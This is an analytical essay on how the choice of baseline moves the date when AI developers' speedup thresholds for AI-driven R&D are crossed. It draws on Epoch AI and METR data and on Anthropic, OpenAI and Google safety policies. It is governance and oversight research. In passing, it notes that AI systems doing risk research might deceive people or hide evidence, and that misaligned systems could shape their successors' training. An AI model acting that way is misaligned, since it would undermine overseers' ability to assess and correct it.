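None of these measures can supply a 2018–2024 baseline. Epoch AI's standard index starts in 2023. Its analysts could extend it back to December 2021 only by lowering the minimum number of benchmark scores per model from four to three, and they dropped 2019 and 2020 because only two models remained from those years. The estimates for early models are imprecise. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122, which is wider than the gain in 2024. Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate from before 2023.

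METR's series goes back further but has very few early points. GPT-2 could handle tasks of about two seconds in 2019, and GPT-3 could handle tasks of about nine seconds in 2020. For a baseline that starts in 2018, and in practice for 2020–2024 as well, an analyst has to use effective compute instead.

The two kinds of baseline then need a common unit, and a simple conversion fails. Suppose effective compute grew at Anthropic's 35x a year while the index rose 8.3 points a year. If each point required the same growth in effective compute, 15.5 points a year would correspond to 35 to the power 1.85, or about 730x a year. Training compute grew 4.4x, so better algorithms and post-training would have had to supply about 165x a year. Public estimates give a total of only 123x, even with a full tenfold gain from reasoning models in a single year. Either these estimates miss a great deal of software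 progress, or each point on the index required less growth in effective compute after 2024.

A gain of twice as many points on the index need not mean twice as much progress. The index uses item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of success. In the version that Epoch AI uses for its maths index, a model whose ability matches a typical question answers it correctly half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73% and a second raises it to 88%, so equal steps on the scale add 23 percentage points and then only 15. Neither a unit of ability nor a percentage point corresponds to a fixed amount of research, usefulness or danger.

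Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths, so a length that doubles every 89 days counts as steady progress. If progress is measured in minutes instead, it speeds up every year, and a company could repeatedly declare a 2x speedup without any change in the doubling time. A threshold that refers to "the rate of progress" therefore has to specify the scale as well as the dates.

### Slope tests on Anthropic's own models

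Anthropic looks for changes of slope on its own version of the index, adapted from Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so the two scales do not match. Todd was told, for example, that Anthropic fixed its scale by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI uses the June version instead, and gives the October version 134.3. Slopes in points per year therefore can't be compared directly between the two indexes, though a difference of scale alone would not change the ratio between two slopes on the same index.

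The question of whether the trend had bent became pressing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd estimated from the chart in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. That is a 3x speedup, or 2x if one allows another month for the model to reach full release. Outside analysts found the model roughly on trend when its score was converted to Epoch AI's scale.

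Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index and may have been catching up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. In any case, a single model hardly moves a fitted trend. Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup from AI was below 2x.

Later estimates moved closer to 2x. Anthropic's public August risk report put the speedup below 2x, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, the central estimate was just below 2x, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low but said an overall speedup above 2x seemed plausible. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave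 about 1.7x, and METR estimated 1.9x in November.

These figures do not form a clean upward series because they rest on different evidence. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express reports that there were three such models and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Based on public models alone, thezvi notes, one can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same.

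The difference between a one-off jump and a change of slope matters when judging whether a 2x speedup is sustained. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and one model adds a one-off jump of 7.5 points. After one year the total gain is 22.5 points, which looks like a 1.5x speedup. The apparent speedup falls to 1.25x after two years and below 1.2x after three. If the slope had changed instead, the ratio would stay the same. The two are hard to tell apart with only a year of data, and the company's unreleased models are then the best evidence available.

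Epoch AI's public scores show how much the measured change in pace depends on where one puts the break. The table gives the average pace after the break divided by the average pace before it, using the best Claude model at each date, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

| Where the new pace begins | If the count stops when Claude Fable 5 came out (9 June 2026) | If it stops at the end of August 2026 |
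|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1.5x | 0.9x |

No Claude model beat Fable 5 in Epoch AI's data during those summer months, so the later stopping date spreads the same gain over more time. The calculation is crude because it relies on two or three models on each side, and each recent score is uncertain by about plus or minus three points. But the range of results, from a slowdown to most of the way to a 2x speedup, comes entirely from the choice of two dates.

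METR had many more data points, including internal ones. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, reports that the pace on Anthropic's index rose from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025. METR's result also depends on choices like those in the table, as its range of 1.1x to 2.9x shows.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its baseline too slow and its speedup too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the comparison across companies would be misleading instead. An industry baseline and a company baseline can therefore give different speedup estimates for the same dates.

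The cause of the acceleration is also harder to establish for late 2025 than for summer 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of it, and that AI's share grew afterwards. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. But according to the Korean summary, Anthropic removed a planned check of its compute allocation from the assessment partway through, so outsiders have less evidence on whether the company shifted chips between uses.

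METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of it after Epoch AI's breakpoint. If progress in Anthropic's models sped up at the breakpoint as much as the industry's did, a baseline from before April 2024 would raise METR's 1.9x to about 3.5x (1.85 × 1.9). Anthropic released too few models before 2024 to tell whether this happened.

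## How the baseline moves the date on which 2x or 5x is crossed

Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A company whose baseline comes from before the change can therefore declare a 2x speedup at about half the pace that a company with a later baseline needs. It would reach that threshold earlier by roughly the time the pace takes to double, which could be months or years.

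### A model with steady growth

Suppose the progress index now rises *r* points a year and this rate is multiplied by the same factor, *G*, every year. If the index gains 14 points every year, its rate is constant, so *G* is 1 even though the index is growing.

After *t* years the rate is *r* × *G* to the power *t*. The company crosses its threshold when that rate equals the multiple, *m*, times the baseline rate, *b*. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

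years until crossing = ln(m × b / r) / ln G

For two baselines, the difference between the waiting times is simpler, because *m* and *r* cancel:

delay = ln(higher baseline / lower baseline) / ln G

If the rate grows by a constant percentage each year, a higher baseline delays the 2x and 5x thresholds by the same amount of time, whatever today's rate is. Suppose two companies have the same rate, growing 25% a year, but one uses a baseline of 10 points a year and the other uses 20. The second company declares each threshold crossed ln 2 / ln 1.25 = 3.1 years after the first. The time between crossing 2x and crossing 5x is ln 2.5 / ln 1.25 = 4.1 years on any baseline.

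### Crossing dates on Epoch AI's index

In data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. The table starts from that rate and date and uses three of the baselines worked out earlier: 8.3 points a year before the April 2024 breakpoint, 15.5 after it, and 16.5 for calendar year 2024. The two growth rates are assumptions, so the results illustrate how the baseline affects the crossing dates and are not a forecast.

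| Baseline, points a year | Threshold | Pace needed | Years until crossing if the rate grows 25% a year | Years until crossing if the rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (before April 2024) | 2x | 16.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15.5 (after April 2024) | 2x | 31 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 16.5 (calendar 2024) | 2x | 33 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 8.3 (before April 2024) | 5x | 41.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 15.5 (after April 2024) | 5x | 77.5 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
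| 16.5 (calendar 2024) | 5x | 82.5 | 7.9 | 2.6 |

If the rate grows 25% a year, a company using the oldest baseline would declare 2x in mid-2027 and a company using calendar 2024 would do so in mid-2030. If the rate doubles every year, the gap between the two dates shrinks from about three years to one.

The starting rate is also uncertain, but an error in it moves every date by the same amount. Starting from 16 points a year instead of 14 would bring each crossing forward by about seven months at 25% growth, putting 2x on the oldest baseline two months away. Epoch AI's earlier fit for the whole period after April 2024 has a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year. Starting at 13 would delay each crossing by four months, and starting at 18 would bring it forward by just over a year.

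Errors in the baseline change the comparison between companies. The same fit gives a baseline of 6 to 11 points a year for the period before the breakpoint. A company with a pace of 14 points a year has already reached a 2.3x speedup if the baseline is 6, but if the baseline is 11, it would need another two years of 25% annual growth in its pace to reach 2x.

The 2x date is even less stable with calendar 2024 as the baseline. If o1 had been released two weeks later, this baseline would have been 10.5 points a year, and the 2x date would come two years earlier at 25% growth. The previous section's measurements of 2024 range from 5.5 to 21 points a year, which puts the 2x date anywhere from already past to almost five years away.

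The longer baselines need effective compute, and their rate is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The rebuilt figures are 35x a year for 2018–2024 and 42x for 2020–2024. These give rates only 5% apart, so choosing the later period delays the crossing by less than three months at 25% growth. Using 2024 alone as the baseline, and counting the whole gain from reasoning models that year, raises the figure to 123x and delays the crossing by 16 months compared with 2018–2024.

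On the central estimate, AI sped up aggregate progress in 2024 by about 7%. Correcting the baseline for this moves the crossing only about four months earlier if the rate of progress grows 25% a year, with a range from under one month to nearly seven. If the rate doubles every year, these shifts are about a third as long.

### If the pace does not grow steadily

So far the public index shows little sign that the rate is growing. Epoch AI describes the frontier as advancing linearly since the first reasoning models. If that continues, the speedup against the pre-April 2024 baseline will stay at about 1.7x. The baseline then determines whether a company ever reaches 2x, which would require a baseline of 7 points a year or less.

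A linear trend so far doesn't rule out acceleration that is just beginning, since several accelerating curves also did well in Epoch AI's comparison and small accelerations are hard to see. If the rate started at 14 points a year and grew 25% a year, the index would gain 15.7 points in the first year instead of 14. The extra 1.7 points is much less than the normal scatter of new models. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval runs from 3.7 points below the trend line to 6.4 above it. Even a rate that doubled over the year would add only about 6 extra points, which is still within that interval. Several models in a row above the line would be better evidence than one, but they would take longer to observe.

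The pace can also jump. METR estimated that it rose from 15 to 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index. If it then stayed at 29, Anthropic would have doubled any baseline up to 14.5 points a year but would never double a baseline of 15. With 25% growth on top of the jump, the pace would reach 30, double the baseline of 15, within two months. A half-point difference in the baseline can therefore determine whether 2x is ever crossed after a one-off jump, but it delays the crossing by less than two months if growth continues.

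### Duration clauses and reporting lag

Some thresholds also require the faster pace to last. This requirement adds the same amount of time on every baseline, so it matters relatively little when the pace grows slowly and a good deal when it grows quickly. The table compares the time added by requiring the pace to stay at or above 5x for six months with the delay from choosing a baseline of 15.5 instead of 8.3.

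| Yearly growth of the rate | Delay from the higher baseline | Time between 2x and 5x | Speedup at the end of the six months | Baseline years of progress made in the six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 9.6 years | 5.2x | 2.6 |
| 25% | 2.8 years | 4.1 years | 5.6x | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 6.1x | 2.8 |
| 100% (doubles) | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 7.1x | 3.0 |
| 300% (quadruples) | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 10x | 3.6 |

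In the last row, the six-month clause delays the declaration as much as the choice of baseline does, and the company's speedup is 10x when it declares 5x.

A clause about total progress over a period works differently, because the fast later months make up for the slow early ones. Davidson's warning sign, an average of 2x over 18 months, is an example. If the pace of software progress grows 25% a year, the average reaches 2x about nine months after the pace does, and by then the pace is 2.35x. If the pace doubles every year, it is 3.2x when the average reaches 2x, already past his 3x danger line. The warning would come before the pace reached 3x only if the pace grew by less than about 80% a year.

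Measurement causes a similar delay even when the policy sets no minimum duration. An estimate based on the past year's gain is an average over that year, so it trails the true pace by about six months at either growth rate in the first table. Review adds to the delay. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data, and a company moving at 2x makes about five months of baseline progress in that time. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers reportedly doubt it. If the models had crossed it, the declaration of 10 November came almost four months late, or nearly eight months of baseline progress at 2x.

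Anthropic's provision for expected doublings avoids much of this lag, but the date then depends on a forecast of growth in the rate, and in the public index such growth is hard to tell from a flat trend.

### OpenAI's four weeks

The four-week example in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) implies that the step from o1 to o3 took about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. This figure can be checked against release dates, though the result depends on which model's release is counted as the start.

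| Starting point | Time to o3 (16 April 2025) | One fifth of that time | Index gain | Pace that counts as 5x, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's example | 20 weeks (implied) | 4.0 weeks | 4.4, if the step starts at o1 | 57 |
| o1 (17 December 2024) | 17.1 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 4.4 | 67 |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 30.9 weeks | 6.2 weeks | 11.3 | 95 |

OpenAI's twenty weeks is a reasonable round number between the two measured intervals, and nearer to the o1 figure, but the choice still affects the crossing date. In the model with 25% growth, compared with a company that needs 57 points a year, one that needs 67 crosses eight months later and one that needs 95 crosses more than two years later. The scores add uncertainty, since the 90% intervals for o1 and o3 would allow a gap of 1.6 to 7.6 points.

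The example is also a poor fit for 2024, the year it is meant to represent, because only two of the seventeen weeks between o1 and o3 fell in that year. Starting from o1-preview instead puts about half the interval in 2024, but the interval then includes all of the first few months of reasoning models, when gains were unusually fast.

On this measure, the industry was far below 5x in the summer of 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 4.4 points in about sixteen weeks, almost exactly the time OpenAI took to go from o1 to o3. A single company could be moving faster than the frontier, and an index of general capability could miss improvements that OpenAI would count as generational.

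When steps are this short, safety measures can postpone the crossing even if research methods are as fast as before. In August 2026 OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A two-week pause in the middle of a four-week step would stretch it to six weeks and cut the measured speedup from 5x to 3.3x. Monitoring has a smaller effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that lengthened every step in proportion, four weeks would become 4.8 and 5x would become 4.2x.

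### Whether 5x comes too late

Reaching OpenAI's Critical level commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so a late trigger delays the halt.

A forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this objection. It takes "several months" to mean six, assumes the pace jumps from 1x to 5x and stays there, and concludes that roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the test is met. It calls these assumptions charitable because it predicts the pace would soon reach 10x or 20x.

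On the post's assumptions, six months at 5x produces thirty months of baseline progress, so the figure should be two and a half years. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, so the excess is two years. If "several months" means three, the total is fifteen months of baseline progress. Three years is right if the pace starts at 5x and keeps rising through the six months at a rate that would double it in a year.

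The correction doesn't weaken the objection much, because the post leaves out the progress made while the speedup rises to 5x. In the model, the progress made as the speedup rises from one multiple to another is the difference between the multiples divided by ln G. If the speedup doubles every year, going from 2x to 5x takes only 1.3 years but produces 3 / ln 2 = 4.3 baseline years of progress. On the calendar-2024 baseline, that is about 71 index points, twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A company that waits until six months after reaching 5x would have made more than seven baseline years of progress since passing 2x.

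A company that began its safety preparations only at the trigger would also be far behind, because Clymer and colleagues expect most of them to take two years or more. OpenAI's lower level, High, exists partly for this reason. OpenAI describes it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says that by then it will need significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level requires. High has no multiple or duration clause, so it could come well before 5x. But the only specific safeguard the framework attaches to it is a set of security controls.

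The main reply to the objection is that the 5x test is only one of two ways to reach Critical. The other is a leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which a company could in principle detect before the agent had sped anything up. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The calendar-2024 row of the first table puts 5x in early 2029 even if the rate doubles every year, and a six-month clause would move the declaration to autumn 2029. If OpenAI kept to its timetable and the automated researcher proved superhuman, the leading indicator would be met at least a year before the 5x test could be.

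Neither condition is certain. OpenAI's automated researcher is a system that sets its own questions with less supervision, but it could still be worse than the best human scientists. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* also quotes OpenAI as writing in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". The two indicators could also come in a different order. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast 5x software progress for an AI that matches the best human coder, which is a lower bar than a superhuman scientist. But an aggregate 5x takes roughly a ninefold software speedup, so on their forecast the leading indicator could still come first, though perhaps not by much.

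The post also dismisses the leading indicator as too late, since it is met only when a model already does AI research better than the best humans. Its stronger objection is that OpenAI names no benchmark or method for deciding that an agent is a superhuman research scientist. Without a way to test for the leading indicator, one has to rely on the lagging one, and the full delay calculated above applies.

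The post also argues that the 5x test can't be measured, because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor equivalence between releases, and because the estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues has a wide interval, from 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving. It suggests that a sustained 5x might already lie within the measurement error. Uncertainty in the baseline alone is not that large. If a company measured 5x against the central estimate of 8.4 months, and the true baseline lay anywhere in the interval, the real speedup would be between 2.7x and 8.5x. A measured 2x would mean a real speedup between 1.1x and 3.4x. Baseline error would therefore leave a 5x reading clearly above normal but could make a 2x reading meaningless, which is the best argument for a high multiple. Errors in measuring the current pace would widen both ranges.

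The post proposes replacing the ratio with a fixed level of ability. OpenAI would halt when METR's 50% time horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. This threshold doesn't need a baseline, so none of the delays in this section would apply to it. The post chooses two months in the hope of leaving about two years to prepare, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.5 months. Two years looks optimistic. Epoch AI lists a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, a little over six doublings away, so at that rate the horizon would reach two months around September 2027, sixteen months after the post. Someone would also have to build test tasks that take a skilled person two months.

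OpenAI may be the first to replace its own wording. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal. The new version could change the 2024 baseline, the 5x multiple and the "several months".

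## Fixed, recent, rolling or no-AI: the case for each

Suppose a company doubles its pace of progress by buying more chips, with no help from AI. The company should count its speedup threshold as crossed if the threshold is meant to protect a society that can absorb only so much change at once, but not if it is meant to detect AI improving itself. Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from this difference in purpose.

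### Adaptation or self-improvement

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leans towards the first purpose. Google defines its AI R&D levels by whether a model's research abilities, if poorly managed, could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. It recommends stronger security at the acceleration level because stealing such a model could have lasting effects on society's ability to "adapt to and govern powerful AI models". But the level applies only if developers have used AI to speed up progress, so a burst of spending alone would not count.

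*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on the scenario the company considers most relevant to its decisions, in which automated AI research compounds until effective compute grows by something like 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year. Anthropic treats a doubled pace as a potential early warning of this kind of self-improvement.

A useful test of a baseline is whether a company would reach 2x before the bottom of that range. With the 35x a year in Anthropic's earlier policies as the baseline, a company reaches 2x only when it is already inside the range, whereas with the illustrative 9x a year, it reaches 2x at 81x a year. The August range may count post-training differently from the 35x, but a threshold meant to give early warning still needs a fairly slow baseline.

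People who care about adaptation have good reason to prefer a fixed historical baseline. Legislatures, standards bodies and security teams don't work faster when models improve faster, so they care about the gap between their own speed and AI's current pace, whatever caused it. But a multiple of the 2018–2024 pace measures that gap well only if people were coping with the old pace. They may not have been if, as Clymer and colleagues estimate, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

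In that case a limit on the absolute pace would work better than a ratio. Davidson proposes one as a protective measure. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes, and commit not to go faster unless holding back would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Such a limit needs no baseline, but it requires a harder judgement about what is safe.

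A no-AI baseline tries to isolate how much of today's pace is due to AI, which is what matters for detecting self-improvement.

### Fixed: a baseline that can't drift

If a company's policy fixes 2018–2024 as the baseline, even a slow acceleration adds up over the years. Anyone can see which years the company chose and check them against public data. If several companies adopted the same years and the same measure, outsiders could also compare their speedups.

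The main objection is that a company can cross the threshold for reasons that have little to do with AI research. For example, the 2024 speedup on Epoch AI's index probably came from a change of method, and it alone would have put a company with an older baseline close to 2x. A year of unusually heavy spending on chips could have a similar effect.

Someone concerned with adaptation can accept this result, because capabilities were arriving almost twice as fast and regulators had to deal with them whether or not AI had done the research. Someone trying to detect AI self-improvement can keep the fixed baseline and add a separate condition about what caused the speedup, as Davidson does. He also points out that if the natural pace of progress is rising, a company may still need many of the same protective measures.

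Fixed baselines also become less useful over time. If new methods permanently double the normal pace of research, the company will stay past the 2x threshold, which will no longer help it notice a new acceleration. It could add thresholds at 3x or 5x on the same baseline, which would preserve the comparison with the past, whereas replacing the baseline would not.

### Recent: like with like

With a recent baseline, a company can measure the old and new pace using the same benchmarks on similar kinds of models. Its internal records of recent work are also usually more complete. An analyst using a 2018 baseline has to rely on rough estimates of effective compute.

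The drawback of a recent baseline is that it includes any acceleration that has just happened. On Epoch AI's index, a 2x threshold set against calendar 2024 is about twice as high as one set against the years before. This is a serious fault for someone concerned with adaptation, because a company that adopts the 2024 baseline treats as normal a pace that institutions had barely begun to deal with.

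Including the faster pace of late 2024 in the baseline is less of a fault when the goal is to detect AI self-improvement. If people would have developed reasoning models at about the same time without AI tools, leaving that pace out would credit AI with gains that researchers made themselves. A recent baseline can then serve as a rough substitute for the no-AI pace, and analysts can inspect its data.

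A recent period can stand in for a no-AI baseline only if it ends before AI contributes much. The year 2024 meets this condition on most measures of AI's help. METR's window, which runs to October 2025, is more doubtful. A company writing its first threshold in 2027 could not use a recent baseline this way, because its recent years would include agents that wrote most of its code. It would need to go back to 2024, which by then would be closer to a fixed historical baseline.

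### Rolling: a threshold that may never trigger

A rolling baseline always compares the present with the recent past. A company using one never has to reconstruct old data, and it can update its benchmarks freely. It would also notice a sudden change in pace quickly.

A rolling baseline can miss a large acceleration that builds steadily. Suppose the pace of progress grows 50% a year and the baseline is always the previous year. Starting from 1, the pace in the next five years is 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6. Each year is 1.5 times the one before, so a 2x test never triggers, although the company ends up moving at 7.6 times its original pace. With the baseline fixed at the starting year, the test would trigger in the second year.

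A 2x test against the previous year requires the pace to double within a year. A longer window makes the test more sensitive. The table shows how fast the pace must grow each year for the current year to reach twice the window's average.

| Rolling baseline | Smallest steady growth in the pace that triggers 2x |
|---|---|
| Previous year | 100% a year |
| Average of previous two years | 62% a year |
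| Average of previous three years | 45% a year |
| Average of previous five years | 29% a year |

With a three-year window, the company in the example would measure about 2.1x every year and cross the threshold. At 25% growth, even a five-year window gives only about 1.9x, so the company could accelerate indefinitely without crossing 2x.

Defenders of the rolling test could reply that if each round of better AI speeds up the next, the growth rate should rise and the test would eventually trigger. Suppose the pace grows by a factor of 1.5 in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 2.1 in the third. The previous-year test triggers in the third year, when the pace is about 5.7 times its starting level, which is late for an early warning.

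Rolling baselines also produce false alarms after a slow year. If a company's index rises 10 points one year, 5 the next year when the company pauses some training for safety reasons, and 10 the year after, the return to normal looks like a 2x speedup.

None of the company policies discussed here uses a rolling baseline, but a company that picks a new recent baseline each time it revises its policy gets much the same result.

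### No-AI: the right comparison, and nobody can observe it

A no-AI baseline keeps the effects of spending and changes of method out of the measured speedup, because both would have happened without AI. It also still works as AI's role grows and recent years stop being a usable comparison.

A no-AI baseline is difficult to use because the speedup over it is itself an estimate of how much AI helps. Suppose a company's index is rising 20 points a year and the threshold is 2x. If the company thinks AI has raised the pace 1.9 times, its no-AI baseline is 10.5 points a year and it is below the threshold. If it thinks the factor is 2.1, the baseline is 9.5 points and it has crossed. The index rises at the same rate in both cases, so it can't show which estimate is right. The company makes the estimate itself, mostly from evidence only it can see, and has to take burdensome precautions if it crosses.

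That evidence has been weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic ruled out the automation of entry-level research by Claude Opus 4.6. The company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought these follow-ups could push answers towards lower risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even the lowest-risk answer was only "<50% chance" within three months, so it could not show the chance was small.

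Activity figures have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. A company's no-AI baseline could therefore vary widely depending on which of its own numbers it used.

One answer is that nobody else is better placed to judge. In Google's version of this argument, outsiders may work harder than Google to draw out a model's ability to help with weapons, but probably not its ability to do AI research. Google therefore allows itself to use data about its own acceleration.

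Trials could also improve the estimate. Davidson suggests giving a few employees access to a new model and measuring its effect on their productivity in a randomised trial. If a company did this for every major model, comparing each with the previous tools, it could multiply the gains together without asking anyone to give up AI altogether. Five successive gains of 15% would give a total of about 2x (1.15^5). The errors would also accumulate. If each trial had an independent error of about 10%, the product would have an error of roughly 22%, giving a range of 1.6x to 2.4x around 2x. The company would still have to estimate how researchers' productivity affects the pace of progress.

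### Anthropic's July 2026 rule

Anthropic's current rule uses the higher of two baselines, the expected no-AI pace and the fastest pace sustained over an extended period before AI contributed much. It also requires that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the speedup and that further acceleration seem likely. The table applies the rule to four invented companies, each of which made 10 points a year at its fastest before AI contributed much. The expected no-AI pace here means what the company would achieve today with its present staff and chips.

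| What happened | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Speedup over earlier record | Speedup over no-AI pace | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending doubled the pace | 20 | 20 | 2.0x | 1.0x | No |
| AI doubled the pace | 10 | 20 | 2.0x | 2.0x | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
| Spending and AI both raised the pace | 14 | 24 | 2.4x | 1.7x | No |
| AI offset a slowdown | 5 | 10 | 1.0x | 2.0x | No |

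Combining the two baselines fixes the main fault of each. The no-AI estimate prevents a company from meeting the threshold just by spending more, and the historical record prevents a pessimistic estimate of what people could do alone from lowering the threshold.

In the third row, the company is moving faster than any other in the table but hasn't crossed the threshold. That is reasonable for a test of self-improvement but poor for anyone worried about adaptation. The result also depends on how we read the ambiguous phrase "the rate we'd expect". If it means the old trend carried forward, the expected pace in that row is 10, the speedup is 2.4x on both baselines, and AI accounts for 10 of the 14 extra points, so the company would probably have crossed.

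Taking the higher of two uncertain figures also raises the threshold slightly, even if neither estimate is biased. Suppose the true record and the true no-AI pace are both 10 points a year, and the company estimates each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The higher estimate will average about 11.1, so doubling it will take about 22 points a year instead of 20. If the company's pace is growing 25% a year, it will reach the threshold nearly six months later. The record is probably biased upwards already, since it is the fastest of several stretches.

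Every condition in Anthropic's rule has to hold, so each one reduces false alarms but makes missed or late crossings more likely. For his warning sign, Davidson would accept one baseline year of progress in six months, instead of three in 18 months, if AI is highly likely to be the cause and not just a plausible one. Anthropic's rule doesn't relax its other conditions when the evidence about the cause is strong.

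A cautious rule is defensible when crossing the threshold has serious consequences, and Anthropic's competitor commitments can require it to delay development. Such a rule fits less well with Anthropic's description of the threshold as an early warning. In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, which would trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards, may be sensible. Its April wording, which compared progress only with the no-AI pace, would be an obvious candidate.

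### When AI only keeps progress steady

The fourth row of the table is the case that prompted the July revision. It might arise if AI sped up software progress while compute growth stalled. In Anthropic's 9x example, training compute and algorithms each contribute 3x a year. If chip supplies tightened and training compute stopped growing, people working alone would still improve algorithms 3x a year, so effective compute would grow 3x a year, half the old pace on a log scale. If AI then doubled the speed of software progress, algorithms would contribute 9x and the total would return to 9x a year.

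The company would have met the numerical condition in the April wording. It does not meet the July one.

Anthropic doesn't count this case because whatever is slowing progress may keep offsetting AI's contribution, so a steady trend may stay steady. This reasoning is most convincing if the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. A field can need more and more research effort to maintain its pace, and AI would then be supplying the extra effort that new hires used to supply.

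The strongest reply is that some slowdowns have a limit. Growth in training compute can fall to zero, but a company is unlikely to keep shrinking its training runs. Once compute is flat, every further gain from AI adds to total progress. But in the example, the company crosses 2x only when AI has quadrupled the speed of software progress, well past the 3x that Davidson considers dangerous in itself. The company could also cross 2x suddenly. If AI had tripled the speed of software progress and compute growth then returned to 3x a year, effective compute would grow 81x that year, with no further improvement in AI's research ability.

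A second reply is that a company keeping its old pace only because AI doubles its output may depend on AI for its research and risk analysis just as much as one whose pace has doubled. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this threshold because AI systems might by then do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might be able to deceive people or hide evidence.

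Anthropic has partial answers. A separate row of its policy covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, including systems that AI companies use heavily and that could influence the training of their successors. An expected doubling can also count as crossing the speedup threshold, so if Anthropic foresaw that the slowdown was about to end, it could declare the threshold crossed while the pace was still steady. To do that, it would have to forecast both AI's contribution and everything offsetting it, and act on the forecast before the public index changed.

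So far this case seems to have occurred only in a mild form. Epoch AI's index has risen at a constant rate since September 2024, while AI's help to researchers has clearly grown. But a sceptical estimate for spring 2026 put the resulting speedup in overall progress at only about 1.2x. On that estimate, some other factor may have slowed progress by a comparable amount, far less than the halving in the example.

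Few people have published a reaction to the July wording. thezvi finds it harder to parse than the old version "but fine". He is less comfortable with the steady trend, which he finds hard to reconcile with how much AI seems to be helping. He calls the explanation that progress is getting harder to make "a stretch". If he is right, either the index misses some of the acceleration or AI helps less than it appears to. Neither possibility is much of an argument for or against Anthropic's rule, but if the index misses some of the acceleration, a company could have crossed the threshold without its index showing it.

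### Changing the baseline after progress has sped up

A company that replaces its baseline with a faster one after an acceleration can erase the acceleration from its measurements. Suppose it has reached 1.8 times its original pace and resets 1x to its current pace. Its next 2x threshold is 3.6 times the original pace. If it again reaches 1.8x and resets, the threshold moves to about 6.5 times the original pace. A rolling baseline has the same problem, but it moves steadily instead of in irregular steps.

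Some changes to a baseline are justified. New research may show that a company overestimated the growth of effective compute in 2018–2024, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for algorithms. Correcting that figure changes the measurement of the same years, but moving to different years or a different kind of baseline changes what the threshold means. A company should be able to make either change, but the second needs a better explanation, especially if the company is close to crossing the threshold.

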